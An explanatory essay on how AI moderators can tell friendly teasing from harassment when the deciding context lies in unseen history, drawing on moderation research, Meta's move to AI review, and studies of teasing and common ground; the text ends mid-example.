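# How AI moderators should judge behaviour whose meaning depends on unseen history

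## What an AI moderator sees and what it does not

Content moderation means checking what people post against the rules of a platform or community, and hiding, removing or penalising what breaks them. An AI moderator is a classifier or language model that judges people's messages to one another against those rules and may act on its judgement. It can judge many messages without knowing anything else. For example, a link to a fake shop is a scam whoever sends it. Insults are harder to judge because their meaning depends on the people involved and their history with each other.

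After a lost match in an online game, one player writes to another, "you're useless, never come back". The other answers "lol".

Suppose the two have been friends for ten years. They write this sort of thing after every bad game, they will play again tomorrow, and the "lol" is a laugh. Or suppose the sender has spent a month following the target from server to server and telling other players to shun them. The sender means every word, and the "lol" is an attempt to look unhurt. Or suppose the target started a quarrel earlier that evening by mocking the sender's stammer on a voice call. The message is a retort, perhaps an excessive one, and the "lol" is another jab.

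We will call these cases the friends, the persecution and the quarrel. The moderator's visible record is everything it has when it decides: the message, any earlier messages, and any facts about the accounts. If it receives only the two lines of text, the visible record is identical in all three cases. The cases differ in their unseen history, the past dealings between the two people that affect the meaning but are not in the record.

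### From message to action

People, or increasingly language models, first label a large set of example messages as abusive or harmless, and engineers train a classifier on the labelled messages. The classifier then gives each new message a score, such as 0.83 for harassment (unwanted hostile or degrading conduct towards a person).

A large language model can do the same job without that training. The operator puts the written rules into the prompt next to the message, and the model returns a verdict, often with a reason. The operator can then change a rule by editing the text. But large models are slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google, describes the usual compromise, in which small, fast models check everything and large ones handle ambiguous cases involving sarcasm, cultural nuance and complex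 harassment.

A threshold or a rule then turns the verdict into an action. For example, a platform might hide anything that scores above 0.9, leave up anything below 0.6, and send the rest to a human reviewer. People also handle many of the appeals. Kath and colleagues report that language models assist at this stage by summarising long threads for the reviewer and drafting the explanation for the user.

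These systems moderate text and speech on social platforms, in group chats and in games. Speech is harder to judge from a transcript, which omits tone of voice. Kath and colleagues cite work by Irfan (2025) on the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which listeners hear as neutral or abusive depending on the delivery. On a set of short labelled conversations, Irfan's model was 92% accurate using both sound and text, compared with 86% and 88% for two text-only models, but the study did not separately test lines whose meaning depends on tone.

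The biggest shift of 2026 has been at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For years Meta combined older AI detection with human reviewers from outside contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced systems wherever they consistently beat its existing methods. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. By June AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That title applies the 90% to staff, but 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's reporting, describes a fall of more than 90% in human review, and only for certain types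 of content.

How well this works is disputed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average over scams, drug sales and nudity is very weak evidence of how the systems handle the much smaller class of messages whose meaning depends on information outside the record. A human reviewer who sees the same two lines of text is also a weak benchmark for those messages.

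### Four kinds of missing information

The simplest gap is earlier messages that the platform holds but does not pass to the moderator. In the persecution case, a month of messages on the same service would probably settle the matter. Existing retrieval systems can fill this gap by searching a user's past messages and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. Meta gives an example from account theft of how much a wider record can change a reading. Someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless on its own to a human reviewer, but together they revealed a takeover. The obstacles to using more history are cost, delay and privacy. Kath and colleagues warn that the numerical form in which retrieval systems store messages can leak private facts about users that are irrelevant to moderation.

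Conversations on other channels are harder to get. The quarrel began on a voice call, and the game's moderator can't access that call if it ran on another company's app or nobody recorded it. Some of this material exists and could reach the moderator, but it mostly arrives as a screenshot from one of the two people, who chooses where the screenshot starts.

An AI moderator also cannot see offline events. The harasser may sit behind the target in class, or the two friends may have been at a wedding together last weekend. Platforms don't record these events, so a longer log would not include them. Someone can describe what happened, but the moderator then has one person's account, which may be partial or false.

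The last thing an AI moderator does not see is the private understanding between the two people. Between the friends, "never come back" means something close to "see you tomorrow". This is part of their common ground, the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know that they share. A complete transcript of ten years would help a moderator infer that understanding, but the inference could still be wrong. The two people may not even agree, since the sender may think the joke is as welcome as ever when the target no longer enjoys it. A persecutor can also be a former friend, with a decade of cheerful messages on file.

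So a platform can do a lot to shrink the part of the gap that comes from its own archive, a little about the part that comes from other channels, and almost nothing directly about the rest.

### How often detectors use context

Researchers have made little use even of the archive. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) observe that platform rules often define abuse partly by a user's intention, while the software mostly processes the user's words. Their example is a mock threat to kill someone for leaving the dishes yet again, which ToxicBERT, a widely known classifier, flags as toxic and threatening.

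To find out how common the mismatch is, the researchers searched the Scopus database for papers on detecting abuse on social media, published between 2013 and early 2024. They kept papers on English text and ended up with 168. Two researchers then recorded which papers used any of ten kinds of information beyond standard text processing. The appendix lists the papers under each kind, which gives these counts:

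| Kind of information | What it covers | Papers out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| User metadata | Past activity, location, follower counts | 16 |
| Linguistic cues | Slurs, threats, specialised word lists | 14 |
| Post metadata | Likes, shares, mentions, hashtags | 10 |
| Graph structure | Who connects and interacts with whom | 10 |
| Images and video | Visual material in the post | 8 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone of the text | 8 |
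| Conversations | The thread and previous interactions | 6 |
| Topics and themes | Subject matter of the discussion | 4 |
| Psychological features | Personality traits, emotional states | 3 |
| Policies or rules | The platform's own written rules | 2 |

(The main text of the study gives four papers for psychological features; the appendix names three.)

Conversations and graph structure are the rows that matter most for the three cases, because they can describe the relation between two people rather than one account or one post. Fourteen papers used at least one of the two. Three papers combined six of the ten kinds, the most of any, and two of those three used the same dataset. One of those two, Ziems et al. (2020), represents relationships with features that include how similar the timelines of a post's author and target are, and how much the accounts they mention overlap. These are reasonable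 proxies for closeness, but they would help more in telling friends from strangers than in telling friends from former friends.

The percentages slightly understate the use of context because the appendix classes 33 of the 168 papers as surveys, which did not build a detector. Without the surveys, conversation features appear in 6 of 135 papers, or 4.4% rather than 3.6%.

The training data have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also examined 42 English datasets of abusive content from 2016 to 2024. Twenty mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators (the people who label the examples). Fifteen gave annotators some context, either the surrounding conversation or facts about the user or post, and fourteen asked them to identify the target. Only three datasets did all three. An annotator who sees "you're useless, never come back" without context can record only how it reads to an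 outsider, and a model trained on thousands of such labels will consistently reproduce that reading.

The study is a limited guide to current moderation because it covers published research rather than the systems companies run, and it ends just as large language models were beginning to be used for moderation. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on a few statements, with and without contextual cues, and found that the cues affected its classifications. Four older models gave inconsistent results that depended heavily on single words. These examples are too few to measure how well newer models use context, but they suggest that the models can use it when someone supplies it, which would leave the problem of getting that context to them.

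### Two errors and three responses

A moderator can raise a false alarm by flagging harmless behaviour, as when it removes the message between the friends. It can also miss harmful behaviour, as when it leaves the persecutor's message up. The quarrel is harder to classify as either error. Many rules would count the retort as a violation, but a moderator that punishes only the sender has missed what the target did first.

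If the visible record is the same in both cases, better reasoning can't eliminate both kinds of error. Suppose a hundred exchanges contain these exact two lines, and ninety are between friends while ten are part of a persecution. A moderator that removes all hundred makes ninety false alarms, while one that leaves them all up is right 90% of the time but misses every case of persecution. Removing only some of them trades one error for the other, because the moderator can't tell which ten are part of a persecution.

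When the record leaves a question open, a firm verdict reflects some bias, which may have little to do with the two players. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang in which models trained mainly to follow instructions tended to label too little as abuse, while chat models with safety training, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. In another 2025 study, by Jaremko, the same model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one wording of the prompt and neutral under another. Those models are old, and current ones may lean differently.

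The moderator can respond in three ways. It can act on its own judgement, with anything from a mild reminder to a removal or a ban. It can ask someone involved for the missing information before deciding. Or it can abstain, giving no verdict and either leaving things as they are or passing the case to a person. The right response depends on the stakes and on what the moderator could still find out, and choosing it requires a separate rule.

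Abstaining also has consequences, because a message that stays up continues to affect the people who read it. In the persecution, the target and other players see that the insult stands, and the sender learns that the campaign goes unpunished. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, voices concern about language models in effect deciding what speech should stay on platforms as well as what should go. The Board is right to raise both concerns. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) quote the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD making a similar point, that moderation without nuance and human oversight can fail to curb harassment and also suppress legitimate posts.

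Passing the case to a person also has drawbacks. The message usually stays up, or stays hidden, while the case waits, and the Meta employees in Dupré's article describe "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. The reviewer may also see only the same two lines of text. Appeals can add the missing context, and EFF asks that users be able to supply it when they believe a platform has wrongly removed their content, with people deciding the result. This would help the friends if their messages were removed, but not the target of the persecution, who is complaining that the platform left the messages up.

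## Teasing and harassment

*Just Teasing* (2001), a research review by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues, defines a tease as a deliberate provocation that comments on something relevant to the target and is accompanied by playful signals. The remark would be an insult if it lacked the playful signals, or an ordinary joke if it lacked the provocation.

If someone tells a player who has just lost a match, "You're useless, never come back," the remark is clearly a provocation, since it insults the player and tells them to leave. It is also relevant to the player because of the loss. Relevance makes a tease hurt, and an outsider often can't tell how much. "Useless" hurts the best player in the group less than it hurts a player whom the team is about to drop.

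The playful signals are harder to find. Keltner and colleagues call them "off-record", meaning that they suggest a friendlier reading without stating it. In person, the signal might be a singsong voice or an exaggerated scowl. The written message has no such signal, but the target knows how to take it after ten years of the same routine with this friend. A moderator without that history sees only the provocation, so the message looks like a plain insult.

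The definition covers what the speaker does, not how the target takes it, so teasing and harassment can overlap. Someone who keeps teasing an unwilling target may be harassing them, even if the tone is playful. A moderator that correctly recognises a tease therefore still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Mock impoliteness and "just kidding"

Linguists use a narrower term, mock impoliteness, for rude words that both parties understand as friendly. If the target in the friends' case stops enjoying the routine, the next "never come back" is still a tease but no longer mock impoliteness.

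Maíz-Arévalo (2015), in *Jocular mockery in computer-mediated communication*, describes a Facebook exchange in which a woman changed her profile photo and a friend told her to get rid of it because it made her face look fat. The woman replied that she was dying of laughter. She then apologised to everyone else and explained that the two were best friends, and the friend added that this was just how they were. Both women evidently realised that onlookers couldn't know their history, so they explained it. Friends who are alone in a chat have no reason to do this, so a moderator that reads the chat later gets no explanation.

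The linguist Michael Haugh has studied jocular mockery, a form of teasing in which a speaker jokingly belittles something that matters to someone. In *Jocular mockery, (dis)affiliation and face*, Haugh (2010) argues that analysts should look at what the mockery does to the developing relationship as well as to each person's public image. This fits the friends well, because their insults confirm that they can still talk to each other this way. A moderator can't see that by scoring one message for rudeness.

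People other than the target often join in the teasing. In a 2014 study of everyday Australian conversation, Haugh collected 135 instances of jocular mockery. By a preliminary count, the target made roughly 85% of the responses that rejected the mockery, while other people made roughly 80% of the responses that built on it. A long run of jokes may therefore show that the audience is enjoying itself but reveal very little about how the target feels. A moderator should at least check who is joking before treating a lively thread as friendly.

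Speakers can also say outright that they were joking. *Just kidding* (Haugh, 2016) distinguishes jocular mockery, which sounds like a joke from the start, from jocular pretence, which the speaker delivers seriously and only later reveals as a joke. A moderator that judges each message as it arrives may act on a pretence before the speaker reveals it. For example, "I've told the others to kick you from the team" looks like real exclusion until the speaker admits to making it up.

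According to Haugh, a claim to be joking can block the target from taking offence, concede that the remark may have been improper, or rebuke the target for taking things too seriously. The rebuke is the troubling use because it treats the target's hurt as the target's mistake. Bell, Skalicky and Berger (2015), in *The functions of “just kidding” in American English*, searched several collections of American English and found four uses of the phrase: protecting a joke before it fails, repairing one that has failed, returning to serious talk, and setting up a new joke. Washington State University's *just kidding toward better rapport*, an account of the same research, describes the protective and repairing uses as mostly friendly. Setting up a new joke seemed most likely to backfire, because it can escalate humour that was already close to offensive.

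People pair hurtful remarks with "just kidding" often enough that comedy writers use the pairing. In *I'm just kidding*, Saloustrou and Tsami (2025) examined 50 hours of Greek sitcoms and found 18 biting teases accompanied by an explicit claim to be joking. The scenes are scripted, so they can't show how often real speakers use the phrase sincerely. But a moderator that lowered its harassment score whenever it saw "jk" would be relying on a phrase that people also use to excuse insults.

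### Three tests for harassment

A moderator can use at least three tests to decide whether a message counts as harassment. Under an intent test, it does if the speaker wanted to hurt, humiliate or drive out the target. Under an effect test, it does if the target was hurt or humiliated. Under a reasonable-member test, it does if a reasonable member of the group, knowing the circumstances, would find the message unacceptable. Some definitions also require that the conduct be repeated or that the speaker have more power than the target.

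Two more cases distinguish the tests better than the friends and the persecution do. The hurt friend is a player who hears "you're useless" from the same friends every night, answers "lol" every time, and has started to dread logging in. The captain is a team leader who insults every newcomer to make them feel included, but the latest newcomer resents it. The table shows whether the message counts as harassment under each test, assuming the judge knows all the facts.

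| Case | Intent test | Effect test | Reasonable-member test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friends | No | No | No |
| The persecution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The quarrel | Yes, if the sender wanted to wound and not just to answer back | Yes, if the retort hurt | Depends on how much retaliation the group tolerates |
| The hurt friend | No | Yes | Probably not, if everyone in the group talks this way |
| The captain | No | Yes | Depends on whether the group expects newcomers to put up with it |

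The tests agree about the friends and the persecution, and the moderator's difficulty in those two cases is that it doesn't have the facts, so it hardly matters which test a platform writes into its rules. The choice of test does matter in the other three cases.

The argument for the intent test is that it matches how people assign blame. Punishing the captain like a persecutor seems unfair. But the captain's good intentions don't make the newcomer any better off, and a rule based only on intent gives the newcomer no protection.

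The effect test protects the newcomer and the hurt friend, but its verdict depends on something the speaker may have no way of knowing. The hurt friend has answered "lol" for months, and the others would be astonished to learn that they were harassing anyone. The test can also excuse real malice, because it would clear the sender if the target of the persecution was thick-skinned or never saw the messages.

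The reasonable-member test avoids both results because it doesn't depend on either person's private state of mind. People can also learn its standard in advance. But someone has to decide how much the imagined member knows, and a member who sees only the two lines of text can't judge them any better than the moderator can.

Someone also has to decide which group's standards apply. Chang and Haugh (2021), in *Teasing and claims to non-serious intent in Chinese talk shows*, examined 25 exchanges in which people on variety shows in mainland China and Taiwan claimed to be kidding. They note that the limits of acceptable teasing depend on the immediate exchange and on the wider culture. A moderator that applied the standards of a polite hobby forum to a group of old teammates would keep flagging harmless teasing. But deferring to each group's standards can be unfair to newcomers, since some groups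 are used to treating them badly and they had no part in setting those standards.

### Do good intentions show?

The five studies in *Intentions in Teasing* (Kruger, Gordon and Kuban, 2006) suggest that intentions are hard to read, which would make an intent test hard to apply. In each study, the teaser and either the target or an outsider rated the same tease. Higher numbers in the table mean the rater saw the tease as more benign.

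| Study | Scale | Teaser | Target or reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roommates | 1–11 | 7.77 | 6.82 |
| Couples, man teasing woman | 1–11 | 8.23 | 7.97 |
| Couples, woman teasing man | 1–11 | 8.27 | 7.71 |
| Friends and family | 1–11 | 8.49 | 6.53 |
| Readers who saw only the tease | 1–11 | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Readers who also saw the teaser's reasons | 1–11 | 7.52 | 6.79 |
| Laboratory, playful instructions | 0–5 | 2.56 | 2.45 |
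| Laboratory, hostile instructions | 0–5 | 1.39 | 1.81 |

The researchers recruited 35 pairs for the roommate study by going door to door. In each pair, one roommate described a time they had teased the other, and both then rated it in private. Their ratings correlated at 0.55, so they broadly agreed on which teases were worse, but the teasers rated them as about one point kinder than their roommates did.

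The teasers had chosen the occasions, and they may have picked the funny ones. The study of 35 couples dealt with this by having each partner recall one tease they had made and one they had received. The gap was smaller but remained, whoever had recalled the tease. The couples also rated the intentions behind each tease. No teaser rated their own intentions below the midpoint of the scale, and the targets consistently rated those intentions lower than the teasers did.

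The friends-and-family study shows the largest gap, but it is weaker evidence than the others because the 42 teasers and 45 targets recalled different events. It also suggests a second reason for the disagreement. When asked how important it was that the teaser was only kidding, teasers gave an average rating of 9.31 and targets 6.31, so targets may recognise a friendly intention but think it excuses less than the teaser does. The gap was widest for teases about appearance and about sex or relationships, and much narrower for teases about behaviour, though the researchers warn that they made this comparison after the fact.

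In the study that comes closest to a moderator's position, Kruger and colleagues asked 315 students to write down something they had said when teasing a friend, roommate or relative. Half of them also explained why they had said it. Another 315 students each read one account and rated the tease. Readers who saw no explanation rated the tease a full point lower than its author did. An explanation reduced the gap to 0.73 points, or by about a quarter, but that effect was on the edge of statistical significance. A platform that lets users explain their jokes on appeal should expect the explanations to help a little.

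The last study tested what happens when the intention is bad. Groups of three students who had just met took part in a ten-minute interview, and one of them then wrote a description of another. The researchers told some writers to give the person a playful ribbing and others to bring the person down a peg. The writer, the target and the third student each rated the writer's intentions out of 5, with higher scores meaning kinder. In the hostile condition, the writers rated their own intentions at 1.46, while the targets rated them at 2.10 and the third students at 2.15, so both the targets and the observers missed some of the malice. In the playful condition, the difference between writers and targets was too small to draw a conclusion from. The researchers suspect this was because the writers felt uncomfortable mocking someone they barely knew.

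The observers' ratings did not differ significantly from the targets' on any measure. But the students had known each other for only a few minutes, so the targets had no shared history that the observers lacked. Between old friends, the target knows far more than a neutral outsider, so we can't conclude from this study that the outsider could stand in for the target.

The studies are also limited because the participants were all young, mostly students at one American university, and mostly remembered their teases or produced them on instruction. But the direction of the result was the same for roommates, couples, friends and readers. This creates a serious problem for any rule that makes harassment depend on intent, because a moderator applying it will be tempted to ask the speaker. In the study with readers, all but 7.6% of the teasers rated their own intentions above the midpoint, so nearly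 everyone will say they were joking. Most of them will be sincere, but persecutors will say it too, so the answer barely helps the moderator distinguish between them.

Asking the target doesn't establish what the speaker intended either, because targets underrated good intentions in some of the studies and bad intentions in another. The target's account is much better evidence of how the behaviour affected them, which is one argument for rules that give special weight to complaints made by the target (self-reports).

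A better rule would use the other two tests to decide whether the conduct should stop, and use intent to set the penalty. The moderator would ask the captain to leave the newcomer alone, without putting a mark on the captain's account. The persecutor would face a ban if the evidence showed a campaign. A moderator who misjudged intent would usually get the severity of the response wrong but still protect the target.

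### How targets read a tease

Targets of teasing, like moderators, have to infer the speaker's intention. In *That's not funny*, a 1996 study of responses to teasing, people who had been teased reported using four kinds of cue: background knowledge, context, paralinguistics (how the speaker sounded) and "self" (cues that come from the recipient). They saw humour more often than seriousness, and responded more positively when they saw humour.

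Background knowledge contributed most to the association between the cue, the perceived intention and the response. This does not show that background knowledge is the cue people use most, or the one that makes them most accurate, because the study relied on recipients' reports and did not check their readings against what the teasers meant. "Self" was the strongest link between the intention recipients perceived and their response.

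Still, an AI moderator that reads text can use little of this list. Most background knowledge comes from history it hasn't seen, it can't hear a voice in a typed message, and it can't observe the recipient's private state. It has only the context, or as much of it as the platform supplies.

The people watching can also change how a target reads a tease. Kim and Palomares tested this in *The Role of a Bystander in Targets’ Perceptions of Teasing Among Friends* (2022), using pairs of close friends playing a Where's Waldo puzzle game. They secretly gave one friend the answers and told that friend to tease the other after each of two rounds. Some pairs were alone, while others shared the room with a stranger who pretended to mark papers and either stayed silent or laughed at the teasing. Afterwards, the teasers reported how playful and how provocative they had meant to be, and the targets guessed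 what the teasers had intended.

The analysis covered 149 pairs. When the friends were alone, the correlation between the teasers' reported goals and the targets' guesses was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.60 with the silent stranger and −0.03 with the laughing stranger. The researchers suggest that targets pay closer attention in front of an audience because they might be embarrassed, but that unexpected laughter distracts them.

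The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Kim and Palomares had predicted that any bystander would make targets more accurate, but they found no difference when they combined the two bystander groups. The contrast appeared only when they analysed the groups separately, and the group with the silent stranger had only about 40 pairs. Most participants were women, and the teasing was mild.

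The results for pairs who were alone are perhaps more useful for judging private chats, which also have no audience. The more provocative the targets thought their friend was being, the more hurt they felt, with a correlation of 0.76. Their hurt was unrelated to what the friend had actually meant (−0.05), even though these were close friends in the same room who could hear each other's tone and see each other's expressions. An AI moderator that inferred the sender's intention perfectly would still need separate evidence about how the target felt.

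The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on laughter from third parties. A stranger's laugh didn't help targets read the goals of the friend who teased them, though the researchers had expected it to help targets see the tease as playful. They acknowledge that a friend's laugh might work differently. In a game channel, though, a "hahaha" from another player mainly shows that that player found the tease funny.

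### Playful signals in text

Text preserves some signals of play. The Facebook users whom Maíz-Arévalo studied replaced smiles and tones of voice with emoticons, typed laughter, repeated letters and strings of exclamation marks. They also exaggerated. When one user posted a yoga pose, for example, another replied that he wouldn't be impressed until he saw levitation. A model can detect all of these signals and should take them into account, since a message with a winking face is more likely to be a tease than the same message without one.

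These signals are easier to fake in text than in speech. A person talking face to face may smile or flinch without meaning to, but Maíz-Arévalo, citing the linguist Francisco Yus, notes that text has no unintentional non-verbal behaviour. Someone has to type every laugh and choose every emoji. The persecutor can easily add a winking face to each insult, and has more reason to do so after learning that the moderator is lenient towards winking faces. The target can also hide distress by typing "lol".

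Targets of teasing have good reasons to go along with it. In 116 Facebook exchanges from a community of about a hundred people, Maíz-Arévalo found 24 that contained jocular mockery. The targets accepted it in 21 of them, sometimes just by clicking "Like", and ignored it in the other three. Maíz-Arévalo explains that a target who rejects a joke risks seeming to take things too seriously and puts distance between themselves and the group. This was a small sample from the researcher's own network, where most of the mockery was probably welcome. But if targets nearly always accept mockery in public, their acceptance can't be strong evidence that they enjoyed it.

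A made-up example shows how weak a "lol" could be as evidence that an insult was friendly. Suppose that 90 insults pass between friends and 10 come from persecutors. If 90% of the friends answer "lol", and 60% of the persecuted targets do too, to look unhurt or to end the exchange, there are 81 laughs from friends and 6 from persecuted targets. Persecution then accounts for about 7% of the exchanges with a "lol", compared with 10% of all the exchanges. The reply lowers the estimated chance of persecution, but not by enough to settle any single case. If persecuted targets answered "lol" as often as friends do, it would not change the estimate at all.

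Silence is no easier to interpret. The targets of the three ignored jokes on Facebook may have been offended, or may have seen the jokes too late to bother answering.

A reply in kind is usually better evidence than a laugh that the target welcomes the teasing. A target who answers "says the guy who fell off the map twice" has made some effort to join in and has shown that they feel free to hit back. But people who are quarrelling also trade insults, and they mean them. A persecuted target may hit back in self-defence, and the persecutor can then present the exchange as mutual banter. A newcomer may return the captain's insults because that seems necessary to stay on the team.

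Who starts the insults is useful evidence. A target who opens a new round unprompted, when nothing has gone wrong, is probably enjoying the routine, because no one has pressured them to join in. But this can mislead a moderator if the target is trying to stay in favour with a group that would otherwise turn on them.

The absence of playful signals is also ambiguous. Close friends may leave them out because they know each other well enough not to need them, or because the joke is funnier with a straight face. A moderator that treats emoji as proof of goodwill could therefore flag a friendly insult that has no emoji and allow a harasser's insult that includes one.

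## In-jokes and shared knowledge

Friends who leave out the winking face are relying on their common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark and several colleagues spent decades studying how people build it up and use it when they talk. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, say that a fact p is common ground for A and B if:

(i) A and B have the information that p and that i.

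The definition of shared knowledge refers to itself on purpose. Suppose one player failed a driving test last week, and a second player heard about it from someone else but never mentioned it. If the second player writes "nice parking" after a crash in the game, the first can't tell whether the comment refers to the test. Once they have talked about the test, each knows that the other knows, and the joke works.

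Clark and Bangerter distinguish two types of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two people who find out they both work at the University of Illinois can each assume the other knows the stadium. Personal common ground comes from what two people have seen, done or discussed together. The public text used to train a language model covers a lot of what players of a popular game have in common, and the model may interpret their slang better than a new human moderator does. But it starts without the personal common ground between two friends, which is where many in-jokes come from.

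Speakers use shared knowledge to fit each remark to its audience, which Clark and Murphy (1982) call audience design in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*. Listeners assume the speaker chose words that would let them work out the one intended meaning from what they and the speaker both know.

In one of Clark's experiments, people had to interpret "do a Napoleon for the camera" and "do a Nancy King to the salad". Most took the first to mean tucking a hand inside the coat. Nancy King was an invented name, so the second meant nothing to people who knew nothing about her. Some people had heard a story about her that suggested one clear meaning, and they accepted the sentence and understood it as the researchers predicted. Others had heard a story that ruled out any such meaning, and they rejected the sentence.

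Another experiment changed the question but kept the picture and the words "this man" the same. A student handed people at Stanford a photograph of President Ronald Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% answered Reagan and the rest asked which man the student meant. When the student asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20% answered Stockman, nobody answered Reagan, and the rest again asked which man. (In Clark and Murphy's earlier account, two of 20 people took the second question to be about Reagan.) People worked out whom "this man" meant from what the student seemed to expect them to know, and they usually asked when that wasn't enough.

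An AI moderator can't reason in this way on its own behalf, because the sender didn't write the message for it.

### How a phrase loses its explanation

In-jokes become harder for outsiders to follow as people use them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied the way two people settle on a name for something. One person, the director, told another, the matcher, how to put 12 abstract figures in order. They couldn't see each other's figures but could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the figures in different orders. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, follow one pair's name for one figure:

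| Round | Director's description | Words spoken by the pair | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot well above the other | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | "The person climbing the stairs" | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | "Stair climber" | 4 | 2 |

The matcher helped describe the figure in the first round by pointing out a diamond on its right side, which the director confirmed. Once they agreed on a description, it became common ground, so the next description could be shorter.

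An insult can get shorter in the same way. Suppose that years ago one of the friends lost a match, announced on a voice call that they were never coming back, and logged in again ten minutes later. The next day the other friend retold the whole story in the chat. A week later this had become "so much for never coming back", and by the end of the month it was "never come back". Anyone could understand the first version, but the last is exactly what a bully might write.

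The message that explains an in-joke may be the oldest one in the log. A system that gives the moderator the last fifty messages could include several uses of the joke's short form without showing where it came from. The earliest use of the phrase would help more, if the joke began in text and the platform still has that message.

A general dictionary of slang won't help much either, because each group settles on its own names. In Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013), *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, different participants called the same abstract shape an ice skater, a ballerina, a "T man" and a piranha fish. The paper also cites experiments by Fussell and Krauss in which friends decoded descriptions written for them more accurately than strangers did.

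Researchers disagree about how deliberately people adapt to their audience. Rogers and colleagues had 100 students write descriptions of shapes, either for themselves or for one, four or nine other people. The students wrote more for others than for themselves, but no more for nine readers than for one. When another 250 students did a similar task by text chat, larger groups used more words in total, but the opening descriptions were not longer, so the extra words came from the discussion that followed. Rogers and colleagues conclude that people adapt to a group mainly through the back-and-forth of conversation, without much planning. Barr (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, describes the role of common ground in moment-to-moment understanding as still controversial.

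An in-joke is equally hard for a moderator to understand on either account, but which account is right affects whom to blame. If people shorten phrases out of habit, an obscure message is poor evidence that the sender is hiding something. The sender may also repeat a private insult in a public channel without noticing that the audience has changed.

### Hearing every word

A moderator that sees a whole conversation may still understand it less well than the participants do. Schober and Clark tested this with human listeners in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). A director told a matcher how to arrange a set of unusual figures, while a third person, the overhearer, listened and tried to arrange the same figures. All three began as strangers, so the matcher had no advantage from shared history. The matchers placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers, even when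 the overhearers had heard every word. Overhearers who joined late, after the pair had settled on short names for the figures, understood less than those who had listened from the start.

A confused matcher could stop the director and ask, but the overhearer couldn't. The pair moved on as soon as the matcher understood.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark then tried to separate what a listener knows from whether the listener belongs to the conversation. They put 96 students into groups of three. Each group's director did six rounds with one partner and then six with a newcomer, who had spent the earlier rounds in one of four places.

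| Newcomer's place during the earlier rounds | Heard the talk | Saw the figures | Director's words per figure, first round together | Time, first round together | Time, sixth round together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent member of the group | Yes | Yes | 15 | 70 s | 38 s |
| Next door, watching on video | Yes | Yes | 23 | 128 s | 47 s |
| In the same room, unable to see the figures | Yes | No | 46 | 217 s | 49 s |
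| In a separate room, doing another task | No | No | 30 | 196 s | 40 s |

Newcomers who had heard everything but seen no figures were no faster than those who had heard nothing. The difference between 217 and 196 seconds was not statistically significant, and the directors used more words with those who had listened. The directors knew that newcomers who had watched on video had the same information as the silent members, but these newcomers' first round took nearly twice as long as the silent members' did.

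These times measure how quickly the pair worked, so they don't directly show what the newcomer had understood. Errors were rare in all four groups. Part of the delay probably came from directors who explained more than they needed to because they weren't sure the person next door had been following. The researchers also ran the video condition at a different university from the others, although the groups had performed similarly in the earlier rounds.

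The two studies suggest that a full transcript helps an outsider understand a conversation, but not as well as taking part would. Outsiders understand more when they follow the conversation from the beginning and can see what the speakers are talking about. Participants can also ask as soon as they are confused, and the speaker can assume that they have kept up. The newcomers who had heard nothing became almost as fast as the former silent members after only about eight minutes of working with the director.

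An AI moderator with a complete chat log is in much the same position as the person who heard the whole conversation but saw none of the figures. It can reread the log from the start, whereas the students heard the conversation only once. But the log may never mention the voice call that "never come back" refers to, while "stair climber" at least describes the figure.

### Threats that only the target can read

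People can also use common ground to keep outsiders out. In Clark and Schaefer's *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers* (1987), some pairs tried to hide what they were referring to from a listener, and others had no reason to. To hide it, a pair needs what the researchers call a private key, a piece of common ground that the listener lacks. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark list this study among those that confirmed the predictions of their theory.

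Shared knowledge can also hide a threat. Suppose a harasser has found out where the target lives and writes, "love the new front door". The target painted the door yesterday and told nobody in the game. Everyone else in the channel sees a compliment, because only the harasser and the target know what makes the message frightening. A moderator that scores each message for hostile wording would pass this one and flag friends who insult each other as a joke.

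Sometimes the history behind a threat is public. In July 2024 a Facebook user in Peru posted a headshot of a well-known human rights leader that had been altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. The caption accused non-governmental organisations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. The user was an influential member of La Resistencia, a group known for intimidating and attacking activists and journalists. The human rights organisation CEJIL (2025) reported the post and denounced it as a veiled threat.

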